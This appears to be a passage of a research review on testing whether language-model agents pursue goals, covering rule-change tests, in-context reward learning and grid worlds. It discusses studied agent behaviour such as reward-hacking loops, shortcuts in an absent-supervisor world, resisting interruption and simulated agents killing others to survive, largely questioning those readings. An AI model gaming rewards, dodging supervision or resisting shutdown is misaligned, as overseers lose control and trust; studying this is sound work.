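For agents that reused stored answers, accuracy fell from 0.834 to 0.184 (an effect of −0.648). An agent without memory, which solved the task afresh each time, still reached 0.689 after the change. The agents with memory took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one by the agent without memory. An agent that pays a stranger in this way is still trying to repay the friend, but it is relying on an outdated note.

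To find out whether an agent is stuck in a habit, an experimenter needs to know what it would have done if nothing had changed. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) includes this control in a test adapted from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents used three groups of interchangeable tools to schedule meetings, and only one group worked at any time. Group A worked first, then group B. Ye then continued each run from the same saved history in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. The table gives the share of tool calls that went to the working group, followed by the share of turns in which the agent completed the task.

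| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% / 98% | 52% / 100% | 25% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% / 94% | 53% / 75% | 40% / 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% / 100% | 82% / 99% | 17% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% / 80% | 74% / 74% | 23% / 39% |

The first column shows that GPT-5.5 sent almost half its calls to groups that didn't work even when nothing had changed, so its similar share after A started working again doesn't show that it was slow to abandon group B. It was calling several groups at once and usually completed the task, which looks more like hedging than habit. MiMo sent only 40% of its calls to B while B was working, so it had probably favoured A all along, and its 82% isn't good evidence of quick adaptation. DeepSeek's completion rate did drop because of the change, but Ye warns against calling every such failure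 perseveration, because some runs had never settled on the working group.

Ye also tried a prompt that told agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. On a measure that multiplies the shares of correct calls across successive periods, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow the working group closely but didn't do so by default. The higher score is weaker evidence of goal pursuit than it looks, though, because an agent that was only following instructions would now switch too.

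### Asking the agent what it believes

The explanations for persistence differ in what the agent believes, so it helps to ask the agent which key opens the door. If it fetches the blue key and says the blue key opens the door, the explanation depends on what it has seen. If the key hasn't failed yet, the belief is reasonable. If the key has failed several times in plain view, the agent has missed or misread the evidence, which is a capability failure. If the agent says that only the green key works now but still takes the blue one to the door, its belief isn't guiding its choice, and habit becomes the best explanation.

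*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each case, the agent sees a list of numbers and picks one of four responses, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and whether a high value calls for a stronger or a weaker response. The agent can also test cases of its own design. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One number stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses. The researchers asked the agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. They kept these questions and answers out of its later input so that the first set of questions could not serve as a hint.

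Among the six models that had learned enough for their accuracy to fall, it fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. This drop is consistent with all three explanations, but the agents' answers narrow them down. In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%. This model also repeated fewer than one of its earlier tests per episode after the change, so it had little direct evidence of what was different, although its falling scores should have been enough to show that something had changed.

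When agents noticed a change, they often found only part of it. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replaced factor but missed the reversed effect, and in 4.1% they identified the reversed effect but missed the replaced factor. Perhaps agents are slow to reconsider a factor they think they understand. The scoring may also contribute, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change.

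An agent with an outdated rule can still be pursuing its goal as well as that rule allows. One could check this by comparing its later choices with the rule it describes at the end. If it still thinks that a high reading calls for a strong response, and responds strongly to high readings, a mistaken belief explains its errors. If it describes the reversal correctly but keeps responding in the old way, its errors must have some other explanation.

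An agent may discover the new rule late in the episode, so asking it only at the end reveals little about why it made its earlier mistakes. In the example with the keys, it would be better to copy the conversation after each failure, ask in the copy which key opens the door, and let the original continue undisturbed. The experimenter should ask the same question in the runs where nothing has changed, because the question itself may lead some agents to suspect a change.

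## Can learning during play be mistaken for a goal?

An Atari agent can't learn during a perturbation test, because its policy is fixed. The Pong agent will respond to the same frames with the same probabilities in the hundredth game as in the first, however often it misses the ball against the frozen opponent. A researcher can therefore average the results of a hundred games, because they all measure the same policy.

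A language-model agent's input grows with every move. Ten rounds after a change to the game, the input contains ten rounds of evidence about the new version, and the agent may play quite differently than it did at first. Its average score over those rounds mixes its first response to the change with whatever it learned afterwards.

Suppose an agent fails three times after a change and then succeeds seven times in a row. Three different explanations would fit these scores. The agent may have worked out what was different and picked a new method because of the effect it expected, which is goal pursuit. It may have found the new method by luck and then copied it because the input showed that it had worked. Or it may tend to repeat whatever appears most often or most recently in its input, so that one or two lucky successes set a new pattern.

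### Do models learn from reward in their input?

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that language models can do reinforcement learning without any change to their weights, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. In their method, after each attempt at a task, software adds the attempt and a numerical reward to the model's next input. In one version, the model receives alternating instructions to produce something different from all earlier attempts and to use the highest-scoring attempts to produce the best response it can.

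One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and was never told whether an answer was correct. It generated its own rewards by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The model solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts. Song and colleagues also report that performance dropped when the rewards were removed or when the input kept only the last three attempts.

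In another test, the model had to write the abstracts of published papers, with a score as its only feedback. It kept getting closer to the real abstracts over 200 attempts, while the competing methods soon stopped improving. Recall is a poor explanation for this improvement because the papers were published after the model's training ended.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the role of the reward more directly. They stored attempts and rewards in much the same way, but altered the numbers. The model saw the true rewards, random ones, none at all, or flipped ones:

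r_flipped = r_max − r + r_min

Flipping gives the best attempts the lowest rewards. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, made 50 attempts at each of 80 programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests its program passed. It also made 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

The model did better under all four conditions than it did with independent attempts. Random rewards and no rewards worked about as well as true ones. With flipped rewards, the model did slightly worse on the programming problems, but still much better than with no history. In ScienceWorld, where scores spanned about 80 points, the model scored 0.76 points lower with true rewards than with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.40 points lower to 7.86 higher. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit from true rewards.

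In that experiment, the stored attempts could differ between conditions, so Kwon and colleagues also gave six models the same five attempts per programming problem and changed only the rewards. The history improved the result in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but true rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those. If rewards made no difference and ties were rare, true rewards would do best by chance in at least a third of the 147. Ties, which Kwon and colleagues count as showing no effect of reward, must therefore have been common. Some may have occurred on problems where every condition reached the maximum score, so true rewards could not improve the result.

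Their measurements of copying are more revealing. With ten stored attempts in the input, they counted how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote the worst or the best of them again:

| What the input contains | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with that attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
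| True rewards, with that attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

(The study's appendix gives somewhat different figures for the last two rows, with the same pattern.) The rewards shift the copying in the same direction as reinforcement learning would, so the model uses them. But seeing a bad program makes the model more likely to write it again, and a low reward only partly undoes this. Moving the best program to the end of the list has a much larger effect than any change to its reward. Telling the model to try something different has almost no effect.

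### Are the two studies in conflict?

The two studies share only one environment, ScienceWorld, but their experiments there differ. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, and their histories included both the rewards and whether each attempt had succeeded. Kwon and colleagues used two models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which had to name an action without giving any explanation. None of their open models had more than 9 billion parameters, and they didn't test any model above 100 billion.

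The comparisons without rewards differ too. In one version, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, which marks all the model's attempts as worthless, so an instruction to build on the best ones may not make sense. In another, they left the rewards out but also told the model only to explore. They judged these versions by the best result so far, which favours varied attempts, whereas Kwon and colleagues plotted the score of each new attempt. The wording of rewards may also matter, since flipping them clearly hurt performance when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success".

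Running both sets of reward changes on the same models and tasks would help settle the dispute. For now, it seems likely that small models mostly copy and that larger ones can make more use of rewards in at least some tasks.

Neither result by itself shows whether a model has a goal. If a model improves because of the reward, it might be estimating what a new move would earn, or it might be copying and varying its highest-scoring attempts. If it improves just as much with false rewards, the improvement is poor evidence that it was trying to earn them, but it may still have a goal. The prompt states the programming problem, so a model trying to write a correct program has good reason to ignore a label saying that a working program failed. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a model that fails to understand the rewards from one that overrides them with its own preferences.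 To tell these apart, an experimenter would need a task in which the model can learn what to aim for only from the reward.

### Games that nobody has written about

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a task with 20 new text games whose rules are hidden and sometimes contrary to common sense. In one game, taking a co-worker's lunch helps a player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and plays each game five times, or ten times if it is hard. The same actions always have the same results, so luck doesn't affect the feedback.

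The record of earlier episodes matters in these games. Li and colleagues compared agents that kept the full record with agents that lost it after each episode. They measured learning as the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three. Kimi K3's scores rose by 16.9 points with the record and 0.3 without it. Claude Opus 5's rose by 11.4 points with the record and fell by 5.1 without it.

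To see whether agents had learned a rule or only a winning sequence, Li and colleagues designed ten of the games so that the characters, objects or layout change in every episode while the rule stays the same. They also made a fixed version of each, in which the same situation recurs. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode in the fixed versions but only 2.23 in the changing ones. Opus 5's gain fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max's rose from 3.16 to 3.57.

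Copying probably explains some of the slowdown, since some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. But an agent can also learn slowly because it is cautious. In a game called SynergyCorp, Opus 5 applied a rule about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. This slowed Sonnet down, but an agent trying to please its boss could reasonably do the same.

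An agent can also learn the rules but fail to turn them into a strategy. In Haunted Inn, the player must give each guest a room that is safe for them. In one run, Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly, then gave each guest the first suitable room until a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. This was a failure of planning, and therefore of capability. In the next episode, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. Copying the previous episode can't explain that change, because the agent had done the opposite there. A purposeful change of plan is a better explanation, although the evidence comes from only one run.

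Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 students play each game. The best player in each game reached an average peak of 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent, Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness. This comparison favors the students, because it sets the best of more than 20 people against an agent's average over three trials. The top five people averaged 75.1. In the fixed games, the agents also repeated themselves more from one episode to the next. The similarity between the action sequences of successive episodes was 0.66 for the agents and 0.54 for the top three people. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and agents 22%. The agents' repetition could be habit, but it could also be a sensible decision to stay with a method that works when only a few episodes remain.

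### Practice at an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is a much longer test that uses a card-based board game of the same name about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because few people write about it. An agent plays the opening part of the game ten times, knowing that only the last two playthroughs count. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of those two. The record soon becomes too long for the model's input, so software condenses it, and the agent has to keep notes to retain specific details.

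In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. The agents also tried few of the 32 basic kinds of card deck, even though they could experiment freely in the early playthroughs.

Newer models do improve with practice. Epoch AI now compares a model's result after eight practice playthroughs with its result in separate runs without practice, where it plays only twice and has to score immediately. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved two to three more. More recently, Epoch AI's Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.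 Epoch AI calculates the human figures differently, subtracting the results of the first two playthroughs from those of the last two, because people who have practiced can't start again as beginners. It notes that this may exaggerate how much people learned.

The separate runs without practice control well for initial skill, but they don't show what a model learned. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it learned to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player also did. Epoch AI then banned the card and removed it from the reference material, so agents in later runs never saw it. A perturbation test would instead ban the card after the eighth playthrough, once an agent's notes depend on it, and tell the agent about the ban. An agent pursuing the objectives should then redesign its deck and route, while one copying its notes should keep following a plan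 that relies on the card.

### Separating learning from copying

An invented game shows what different controls can reveal. In each round, the agent crosses a river by bridge or by ferry. Its only instruction is to earn as many points as possible. Its input lists 15 bridge crossings, which paid 10 points each, and 5 ferry crossings, which paid 2 points each. Before the next round, the experimenter makes one of three changes. The table shows what three kinds of agent would choose after each change.

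| How the agent chooses | The two payments are swapped in the record | A sign announces a 12-point toll on the bridge | One sentence stating the payments replaces the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates what each crossing will earn | ferry | ferry | bridge |
| Copies its highest-scoring round | ferry | bridge | no preference |
| Repeats its most common move | bridge | bridge | no preference |

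Kwon and colleagues swapped the payments, which changes the reward but keeps the trajectory the same. Any difference in the agent's choice must therefore come from the reward. The test detects an agent that only repeats its most common move, but an agent that repeats the move from its best round still passes.

The toll separates the first agent from the other two because no earlier round shows the ferry earning more than the bridge. The experimenter should score only the first choice after the sign appears, because an agent that pays the toll once and then switches may have learned from the loss without anticipating it. If there is no sign, the agent has no reason to avoid the bridge until it has paid the toll, so the experimenter should instead score its first choice after paying.

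Replacing the record with a sentence removes the moves that an agent could copy but keeps the facts it needs. Kwon and colleagues similarly replaced the stored programs with written reflections on them. The share of new programs that matched any of the old ones fell from 30.5% to about 12%, below the 16.3% they found with no history.

Clearing the record completely cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Without the record, none of the three agents has information about the reward for either crossing, so none should have a preference. If the real agent still prefers the bridge, the preference must come from the prompt or from training. If the preference disappears, it came from the record, which is consistent with all three explanations. Shortening the record has the same weakness, because it removes evidence along with examples to copy.

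Another argument is that experimenters shouldn't treat learning as contamination at all. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. A language model with fixed weights can adapt only through its input, so clearing that input after every move would remove the ability the test is meant to detect. Someone who gets better at chess with practice may be improving because they want to win. Song and colleagues go further, citing the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the total reward received. If that is right, learning to earn more reward is a large part of pursuing a goal.

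This is a good reason not to count a failure against an agent when the experimenter has deleted what it knew. To test whether an agent can pursue a goal by learning, it makes more sense to keep the history and vary its rewards or order. Even then, a rising score is not enough to show that the agent has a goal. The agent that copies its highest-scoring round also earns more with experience, even though it would accept a 12-point toll to collect 10 points.

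## What does an agent pursue when its goal is unstated or its cues conflict?

The agent at the river was instructed only to earn as many points as possible. The CoinRun agent received no instructions, so when it ran past the coin, its behaviour revealed what training had taught it to seek. Leaving the goal out of a language model's prompt brings the test closer to the original question about Atari agents, because whatever the agent then pursues must come from something other than its instructions. If it favours the same outcome whenever the prompt gives no goal, that outcome is its default objective.

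Leaving the goal unstated makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. The CoinRun agent had received a reward for every coin, so getting the coin was the right answer. A language model in an unexplained grid has no such history. It may reasonably infer that someone built the grid for a purpose and try to work out what that person wants. If it heads for a square marked G, it may just be making a good guess about the tester. If it goes elsewhere, nobody can say that it missed its goal without knowing what the goal was. Some benchmarks leave the goal unstated on purpose, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which working out the goal is part of the task.

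### Grids without instructions

Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) introduced nine small grid worlds for testing the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. Besides its reward function, each world has a performance function, which measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. In several worlds, the two functions differ.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text. They call the two scores observed reward and hidden reward. At each step, the model receives the grid as characters, the four available moves, and its last four observations and actions. The prompt identifies the model as the A but contains no goal. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons much longer before answering. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world.

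Çağatan and Zhao describe observed reward as what the agent perceives, but their published prompts have no field for it. As far as those prompts show, the models were never told how many points a move earned. Yet the paper interprets several results as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. An agent that can't see the reward may do this by chance, but it can't be responding to the points.

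In Boat Race, the agent earns reward by crossing arrow tiles in the direction of the arrows, and the designers want it to complete laps. It can also collect reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back. In one episode, GPT-5-mini started doing this after step 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued.

The scores cast doubt on the idea that GPT-5-mini was exploiting the reward. Its hidden score averaged 12.66 and its observed score 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 48.42 and 24.07, so laps earned more of both. GPT-5-mini may not have known what to do. GPT-OSS-20B also moved back and forth in mazes where it was looking for a goal. Removing the arrows would help test this explanation, because an agent that is merely stuck should oscillate between plain tiles just as often. More reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini,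 whose hidden score rose to 21.2 at the high effort setting. Çağatan and Zhao call this score comparable to 12.66 and conclude that the loop is a stable tendency, but 21.2 is two-thirds higher.

They also tested whether the missing goal was to blame, by telling Instruct to complete laps:

| Agent in Boat Race | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, no stated goal | −9.06 | −19.94 |
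| Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| Thinking, no stated goal | 48.42 | 24.07 |

The paper concludes that an unclear task is not the main problem, because Instruct with a stated goal still did worse than Thinking without one. Yet stating the goal closed 54% of the gap between the two models (31.02 of 57.48 points). The paper also describes Instruct's original behaviour as a clear exploit, although that behaviour scored badly on both measures. A capability failure is the simplest explanation for the shortfall that remains once Instruct is told to complete laps.

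Thinking's laps are the more interesting result, since nobody asked for them. They might reflect some default objective, but a ring of arrows also suggests driving laps to almost anyone who has played a racing game. The model may also have read about Boat Race, which has been public since 2017. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the descriptions to prevent recall but kept the layouts, so the model might still have recognized the game.

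### A good score for the wrong reason

In the Safe Interruptibility world, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down on its way to the goal. The hidden score is high if the agent neither avoids nor disables the interruption. Thinking averaged 41.27 and GPT-5-mini averaged −17.77, so one might conclude that Thinking accepts being shut down and GPT-5-mini resists it.

Thinking's reasoning, however, shows that it mistook the I for an item to collect and walked straight into it. After the tile shut it down, Thinking concluded that the item "must have been picked up". It showed the behaviour that the score was supposed to reward because it misunderstood the tile.

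Moving the I tile off the shortest route could have exposed the mistake without anyone reading the reasoning. An agent that accepts interruption would have no reason to visit the tile there, while one trying to collect it should make a detour, as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did for the useless key. Some visits will happen by accident, as they did with the coin in CoinRun. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up to the test with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line. Visits to the I should therefore count as evidence of collecting only to the extent that they exceed visits to a blank tile in the same place.

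Another world, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut that carries a penalty when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini's observed score averaged 28.09. Its hidden score averaged only 13.39 because that score counts the violation even when the supervisor is absent. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence should have taken the long route when the supervisor was present. The models behaved as one would expect of agents that take the shortest route to the goal and don't know about the penalty, which the prompt never mentions.

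The closest counterpart to the Atari layout tests is Distributional Shift, where the agent has to walk around lava. In the original version, an agent trains with the lava in one place and is tested with it in another. The language models never trained on the first layout, so they faced no shift. They still did badly. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12, Instruct −54.67 and Thinking −6.54, when about 40 was possible.

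In one episode, GPT-5-mini went around the lava and scored 40. In another, it reasoned that it was "directly underneath the clear gap", but it had miscounted the columns, stepped up into the lava and scored −55. If most episodes ended in one of these two ways, these averages mean that GPT-5-mini succeeded in about 22% of them and Thinking in about half. Miscounting columns is a capability failure, and the same models nearly always avoided the water in a world called Island Navigation. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that the models were indifferent to hazards.

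### Training on the reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds. This makes their situation similar to the CoinRun agent's, because the experimenter chooses the reward and can compare behaviour before and after training. Before this training, all four models scored near the minimum.

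In Boat Race, the models learned the loop. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, although the researchers stopped the larger model's run early to save money. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, since the models find the loop at once and never try laps. But trying laps might not have changed much, because Thinking's nearly perfect laps earned an observed reward of 24.07, only about two points more than the loop. The models had little in their reward to correct them, like the mouse whose cheese was always in the corner.

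Training widened the gap in Absent Supervisor too. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and a longer record of past moves made no difference. In Distributional Shift, where the two scores are the same, models of every size learned to do well.

In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode, as reaching the goal does. Çağatan and Zhao think that the models mistook water for the goal. Since every step loses a point, drowning early also scores better than wandering for 50 steps, so the models could instead have learned to end the episode quickly. In one of its training runs, the largest model did learn to reach the goal. An observer who saw only the final behaviour of the models that drowned might have credited them with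 a goal of drowning, when drowning was just the highest-scoring behaviour they had found. The same problem arises outside grid worlds when graders reward something users don't want.

### Completion, speed and points

An agent may also have a stated goal but no instructions about how to weigh speed or risk. WildGrid, the game with hidden weather from *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, is an example. The prompt tells the agent to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It does not ask for a short route or a high score. On the largest grids, which measured 10 × 10, the models differed in both respects:

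| Model | Games won | Steps per win | Score per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 85.2 | −28.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 41.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 73.4 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 52.7 | −8.8 |

The paper suggests that some models had partly inferred two unstated objectives, to save steps and to score well. GPT-5-mini in particular seemed to give up some wins to save steps. On 6 × 6 grids, it won 34% of games, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2, but it needed 23.2 steps per win, compared with 35.1 for GPT-5.2.

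However, the agents did have hints, since their prompt included warnings that actions have costs and that their job was "NOT just to finish", and they could see their score. The averages also cover only the games that a model won. If GPT-5-mini won mainly the easy games on the small grids, its wins would be short even if it wasn't pursuing speed. This explanation is weaker on the largest grids, where GPT-5-mini won slightly more games than GPT-5.2 in half the steps. Comparing only the games that both models won would help show whether easier wins explain the difference.

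Even a real difference in speed might not come from an extra objective. GPT-5-mini spent more of its early moves on actions that reveal the map, which would help even an agent whose only goal is to get the keys and reach the door. A better test would offer two equally reliable routes, a short one through a hazard that deducts points and a long one without it. The experimenter could then vary the penalty and hide the score in half the games. An agent that avoids the hazard only when the score is visible is probably responding to the displayed score.

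### Pulled away from a stated goal

Cues can also conflict with a goal that the prompt does state. Researchers use the term goal drift for two different results of such conflicts. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift means that a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall goal, as when an agent whose job is to check answers rejects some that are already good enough. In the trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, it means moving from the assigned goal towards a competing one. They measure how much less the agent invests in stocks that serve the assigned goal:

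drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Each φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in those stocks, one measured without pressure towards the other goal and one with it. Negative values count as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in those stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure has a drift of 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned the profit goal and pressured to cut emissions. With the goals reversed, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The difference suggests a default preference for low emissions, though that wouldn't explain why agents also drifted towards profit. Arike and colleagues point out that the messages were worded differently in each direction, so one set may have been more persuasive. A more emphatic prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every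 case.

The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. The agents may therefore have had a more general default objective, such as helping whoever seems to need it. An agent with that objective would favour low emissions or high profits depending on who wrote to it.

Menon and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this idea. They had newer models manage the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to see insured patients first. Messages urged the models to see the sickest patients first instead, and critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the models still put insured patients first.

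In another of Arike and colleagues' experiments, agents had to maximise profit as a temporary step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting them. Most agents drifted more after a longer first phase, mainly by failing to sell the old stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the wrong ones it already held, despite instructions to sell them. An agent that had adopted profit as its own goal should have kept buying profitable stocks. Menon and colleagues put the emissions phase first and had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch to profit. Most of these models also bought the right stocks and failed to sell the old ones. Since the pattern is the same in both directions, a tendency to leave things as they are explains it better than a preference for profit or for cutting emissions.

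Menon and colleagues also tested directly conflicting instructions. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, and a user message immediately afterwards told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Those models may have followed the user's instruction because it came from the user, because it came last or because it asked for low emissions. The test never varied these separately. Swapping the two goals would show whether the content mattered, and repeating the system prompt's goal after the user's message would show whether the order did.

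### When is a preference a default objective?

Testing an agent with one prompt and one layout can't show that it has a default objective, because the agent might be responding to some detail of either. The same preference has to appear when the cues, wording and layout change.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) came about as close as possible to giving agents no goal. The system prompt told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Software then called each model repeatedly, passing back the notes it had written. Each model had three runs. GPT-5 and o3 built projects every time, such as a new search algorithm inspired by ants. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature every time. The other three models varied from run to run.

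That consistency is suggestive, but all 18 runs used the same system prompt, which described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. A model that builds a project might be interpreting that prompt in its usual way. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design.

Adding one sentence to the prompt greatly changed how often agents attacked each other in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). The agents lived on a simulated grid, spent energy to move and died when it ran out. The prompt explained these rules and the available actions, which included killing another agent for its energy, but set no objective. When two agents were almost out of energy with no food around, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. With the added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game", it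 attacked in 16.7%.

The rates in this experiment are all multiples of one-sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as five attacks against one about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct and not game-playing. But a player has reason to stay alive too, so an agent whose objective was survival should have attacked in both versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials in both versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from half to none. Preliminary trials with other words for "attack and kill" gave similar results, so one change of wording affected the behaviour and another did not.

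Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch a treasure. When a lethal poison zone lay in the way, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33.3%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 still always complied. The drop could reflect either self-preservation or pursuit of the treasure, because the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on poison "will die soon", and a dead agent can't collect anything. To separate the two, the experimenter would have to make clear that the agent could reach the treasure before it died.

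Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment, and added costs and rewards to the choices. The two measures agreed reliably, though more closely for some models and conditions than others. This agreement makes it less likely that the models' movements were an accident of the environment's layout, but the answers and the movements could still both follow the same familiar associations.

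The main rival to a default objective is that the model recognises a familiar kind of game and plays it in the usual way. To tell them apart, an experimenter could build a grid with two special squares at equal distances from the agent. One ends the episode, the other adds 10 to a counter, and visiting either closes the other. The instructions state these facts but no goal. The experimenter then presents the same grid in three ways:

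| What determines the choice | A maze with an "exit" that ends the episode | An arcade game with a "coin" that raises the counter | Squares called Q and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default objective of raising the counter | counter | counter | counter |
| Default objective of finishing | ending | ending | ending |
| Playing a familiar kind of game | ending | counter | no steady preference |

An average over the maze and the arcade game would hide the difference, because the agent in the last row would choose the counter half the time, just like an agent that chose at random. The experimenter should therefore report the results separately for each presentation, and should also swap the squares' positions and the order in which the instructions mention them. If the preference persists, the experimenter should then move the preferred square further away. An agent with a default objective should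 accept a similar number of extra steps in all three presentations.

An agent that guesses what the tester wants could also choose the exit in the maze and the coin in the arcade game. To detect such guessing, the tester could mention in the arcade version that the study is about short episodes. An agent playing the familiar game should still take the coin, while one trying to please the tester should end the episode. If the agent follows such hints across many games, pleasing the tester may be its default objective, even though it chooses a different square each time.

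## How much of the result comes from the display, the prompt and the harness?

The maze with an exit and the arcade game with a coin were the same grid under different names. An experimenter can also keep the names and change the format in which the grid reaches the model. Take a 3 × 3 room. As a character map, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls, it looks like this:

```
A__
##_
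G__
```

As a coordinate list, with the column first and the row second:

```
agent (1,1); goal (1,3); walls (1,2), (2,2)
```

A description of the room in sentences would read, "You are in the top-left corner of a 3 × 3 room. The goal is in the bottom-left corner. Walls fill the left and middle squares of the row in between."

As an image, with a blue agent, a green goal and black walls:

```
🟦⬜⬜
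⬛⬛⬜
🟩⬜⬜
```

The best first move is always to the right because a wall blocks the direct way down, but the model has to work this out differently in each format.

A language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens. If every character and line break in the map is a token, the wall below the A comes four tokens after it, and the model has to infer that the two squares are neighbours. In a grid 64 squares wide, the square below comes 65 tokens later. The software that divides text into tokens may also merge the # signs for the two wall squares into one token. Arghal and colleagues avoided this merging by making each square one token.

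The coordinate list removes the need to count columns, but it leaves out the open squares, so the model has to infer them. Whoever wrote the description has already interpreted some of the layout for the model. A different but equally true sentence, such as "the goal is two squares below you", would suggest the wrong move. The model typically cuts an image into patches and converts each patch into numbers, and a patch may contain parts of several squares.

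*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same four puzzles, shown as images and as text drawings, to measure how much the format matters. GPT-5 did much better with text on most of the puzzles, often with three to four times the success rate, so its main difficulty was probably seeing the puzzles rather than solving them. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle with text, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. The two open models did poorly in both formats.

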